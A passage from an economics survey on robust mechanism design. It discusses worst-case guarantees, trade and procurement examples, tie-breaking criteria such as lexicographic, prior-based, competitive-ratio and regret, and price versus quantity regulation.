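Carroll acknowledges that research on robustness often gives stronger foundations to mechanisms that people already used or recommended. He thinks this is reasonable at an early stage, when economists can test their tools on problems with familiar answers, but he hopes the approach will also produce a new and useful mechanism for a practical problem. Agreement with practice is weaker evidence if the modeller chose the set of environments to produce that agreement.

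Brooks and Du argue that hard environments can teach economists something new. A seller can do very well when bidders know a lot about one another, because she can offer them side bets. She can also do very well with a single buyer who knows nothing about his value, by charging him the average value. The hardest cases for her lie in between, where each person mainly learns from his information how strongly to object to what the designer wants, and is tempted to exaggerate slightly. Brooks and Du show that, at least approximately, some hardest case always has this orderly structure, and so does some mechanism with the best guarantee. Because of this structure, they expect such mechanisms to be simple as well as "portable", meaning that they also do well in other environments.

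Suppose, for example, that a good costs its one seller either 0 or 25, with equal probability, and is always worth 10 more than its cost to the one buyer. In Akerlof's model of a market for lemons, only the seller knows the cost, and the two trade only when it is low. Brooks and Du find that the buyer and seller could instead have information under which they almost never trade, whatever mechanism they use, unless someone subsidises them.

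If the high cost is 15 instead of 25, a new mechanism secures at least 78 per cent of the gains from trade. The buyer and seller each name a number. A larger sum makes trade more likely, but naming a larger number also moves the price in the other side's favour. The price always stays between 10 and 15. A seller who names zero sells only at 15, and a buyer who names zero buys only at 10, so either can avoid a loss.

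Brooks and Du concede that some of their mechanisms rely on carefully calibrated lotteries, which a designer may be unable to commit to. They also concede that their guarantees require that everyone can always opt out without loss, which can be too strict. Suppose a public project costs 1, and two people each value it at 0.8, apart from a tiny chance that it is worthless to both. Neither would pay for it alone, so both opting out is an equilibrium of every mechanism with this opt-out, and the guarantee is zero. Yet whatever the two people know, a mechanism suited to their information could get the project built almost every time, with each paying 0.5.

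The most basic weakness is that the approach lacks a definition of simplicity. An orderly structure makes a mechanism easier for an economist to analyse, but simplicity should be judged by whether participants can learn to play it. Brooks and Du admit that without a theory of when they can, it is hard to be confident that a mechanism is portable either. They still hope that the approach will lead to good designs and that "we will know it when we see it".

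In *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, Börgers and Li call a mechanism strategically simple if participants can choose a strategy using only their beliefs about the others' preferences and certainty that the others are rational, without considering what the others believe about one another. Every mechanism with dominant strategies qualifies, including the sealed second-price auction. But people made many mistakes in sealed second-price auctions, so a mechanism can meet this definition and still be hard to play.

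### Other ways to choose

Pavan compares several alternatives using a buyer who doesn't know her supplier's cost. Suppose she values $q$ units at $10q-q^2/2$, and each unit costs the supplier 2, 4 or 6. If she knew the cost, she could earn 32, 18 or 8 respectively. The table shows three purchasing plans, each with the lowest payments that keep the supplier honest and willing to trade:

| Units bought at a cost of 2, 4 and 6 | Her payoff if cost is 2 | If 4 | If 6 | Average if equally likely | Worst ratio | Worst regret |
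|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 6, 4 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 0.38 | 20 |
| 8, 4, 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 10.7 | 0.44 | 16 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 24 | 16 | 0 | 13.3 | 0 | 8 |

The first two plans tie for the best guarantee, which is 8. Under the first, the buyer purchases more when the cost is 4, so a supplier whose cost is 2 has more to gain by claiming that it is 4. She therefore has to pay him more to report his cost truthfully.

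Kambhampati (2025) breaks such ties lexicographically. The buyer first compares plans in the worst environment, then in the next worst, and so on. She chooses the first plan because it earns 10 instead of 8 when the cost is 4. In his general result, a buyer using this criterion buys the efficient quantity for every possible cost, with the lowest payments that make this possible. The criterion removes the ties but is as pessimistic as judging by the worst case alone.

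Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2026) break ties with a prior, so the buyer chooses the second plan if she thinks the three costs are equally likely. They suggest that she may need approval from a supervisor who shares her aims but doesn't trust her prior, and who accepts only plans with the best guarantee. A more lenient supervisor might accept any plan with, say, 80 per cent of that guarantee.

Of these three plans, the second is also best by the ratio, while the best by regret is the third, which guarantees zero. The buyer's regret is only 8 if the cost is 6, because there was little to gain from trading at that cost.

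Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025) use this ratio, which they call the competitive ratio, when the buyer has no prior over costs. If she values $q$ units at $2\sqrt q$ and the supplier has a constant unit cost, she should pay him half that value. She then gets exactly half the efficient surplus, whatever the unit cost, and no other payment rule guarantees her a larger fraction. If his cost could be any increasing convex function of output, the best share to offer him falls to about 41 per cent, which guarantees her about 41 per cent of the efficient surplus. Sharing in fixed proportions works here, as it does for Hurwicz and Shapiro's landlord, because it does equally well at every scale.

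Guo and Shmaya use regret to choose a policy for a regulator who knows neither a monopolist's costs nor the demand for its product. If she cares only about consumers and none would pay more than 100, she should cap the price at 50. This balances two risks. If production costs slightly more than 50 per unit, the cap prevents sales that could have left consumers almost 50 better off per unit. If production is free, consumers may pay up to 50 more per unit than necessary. A regulator who cares equally about the firm's profit should instead subsidise sales, up to a limit on the total subsidy, because her main concern is that the firm will produce too little or too much.

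The choice of criterion can also affect whether a government should regulate a supplier's price or his quantity. Suppose the government doesn't know the supplier's cost and is unsure about demand in his market. According to Pavan, a Bayesian government does better by regulating price, while the two tie under the worst-case criterion. If the government uses a prior to choose among the mechanisms with the best guarantee, regulating price is better when demand could fall short of its estimate by a lot compared with the markups it would allow under that prior, and regulating quantity is better when the possible shortfall is small.
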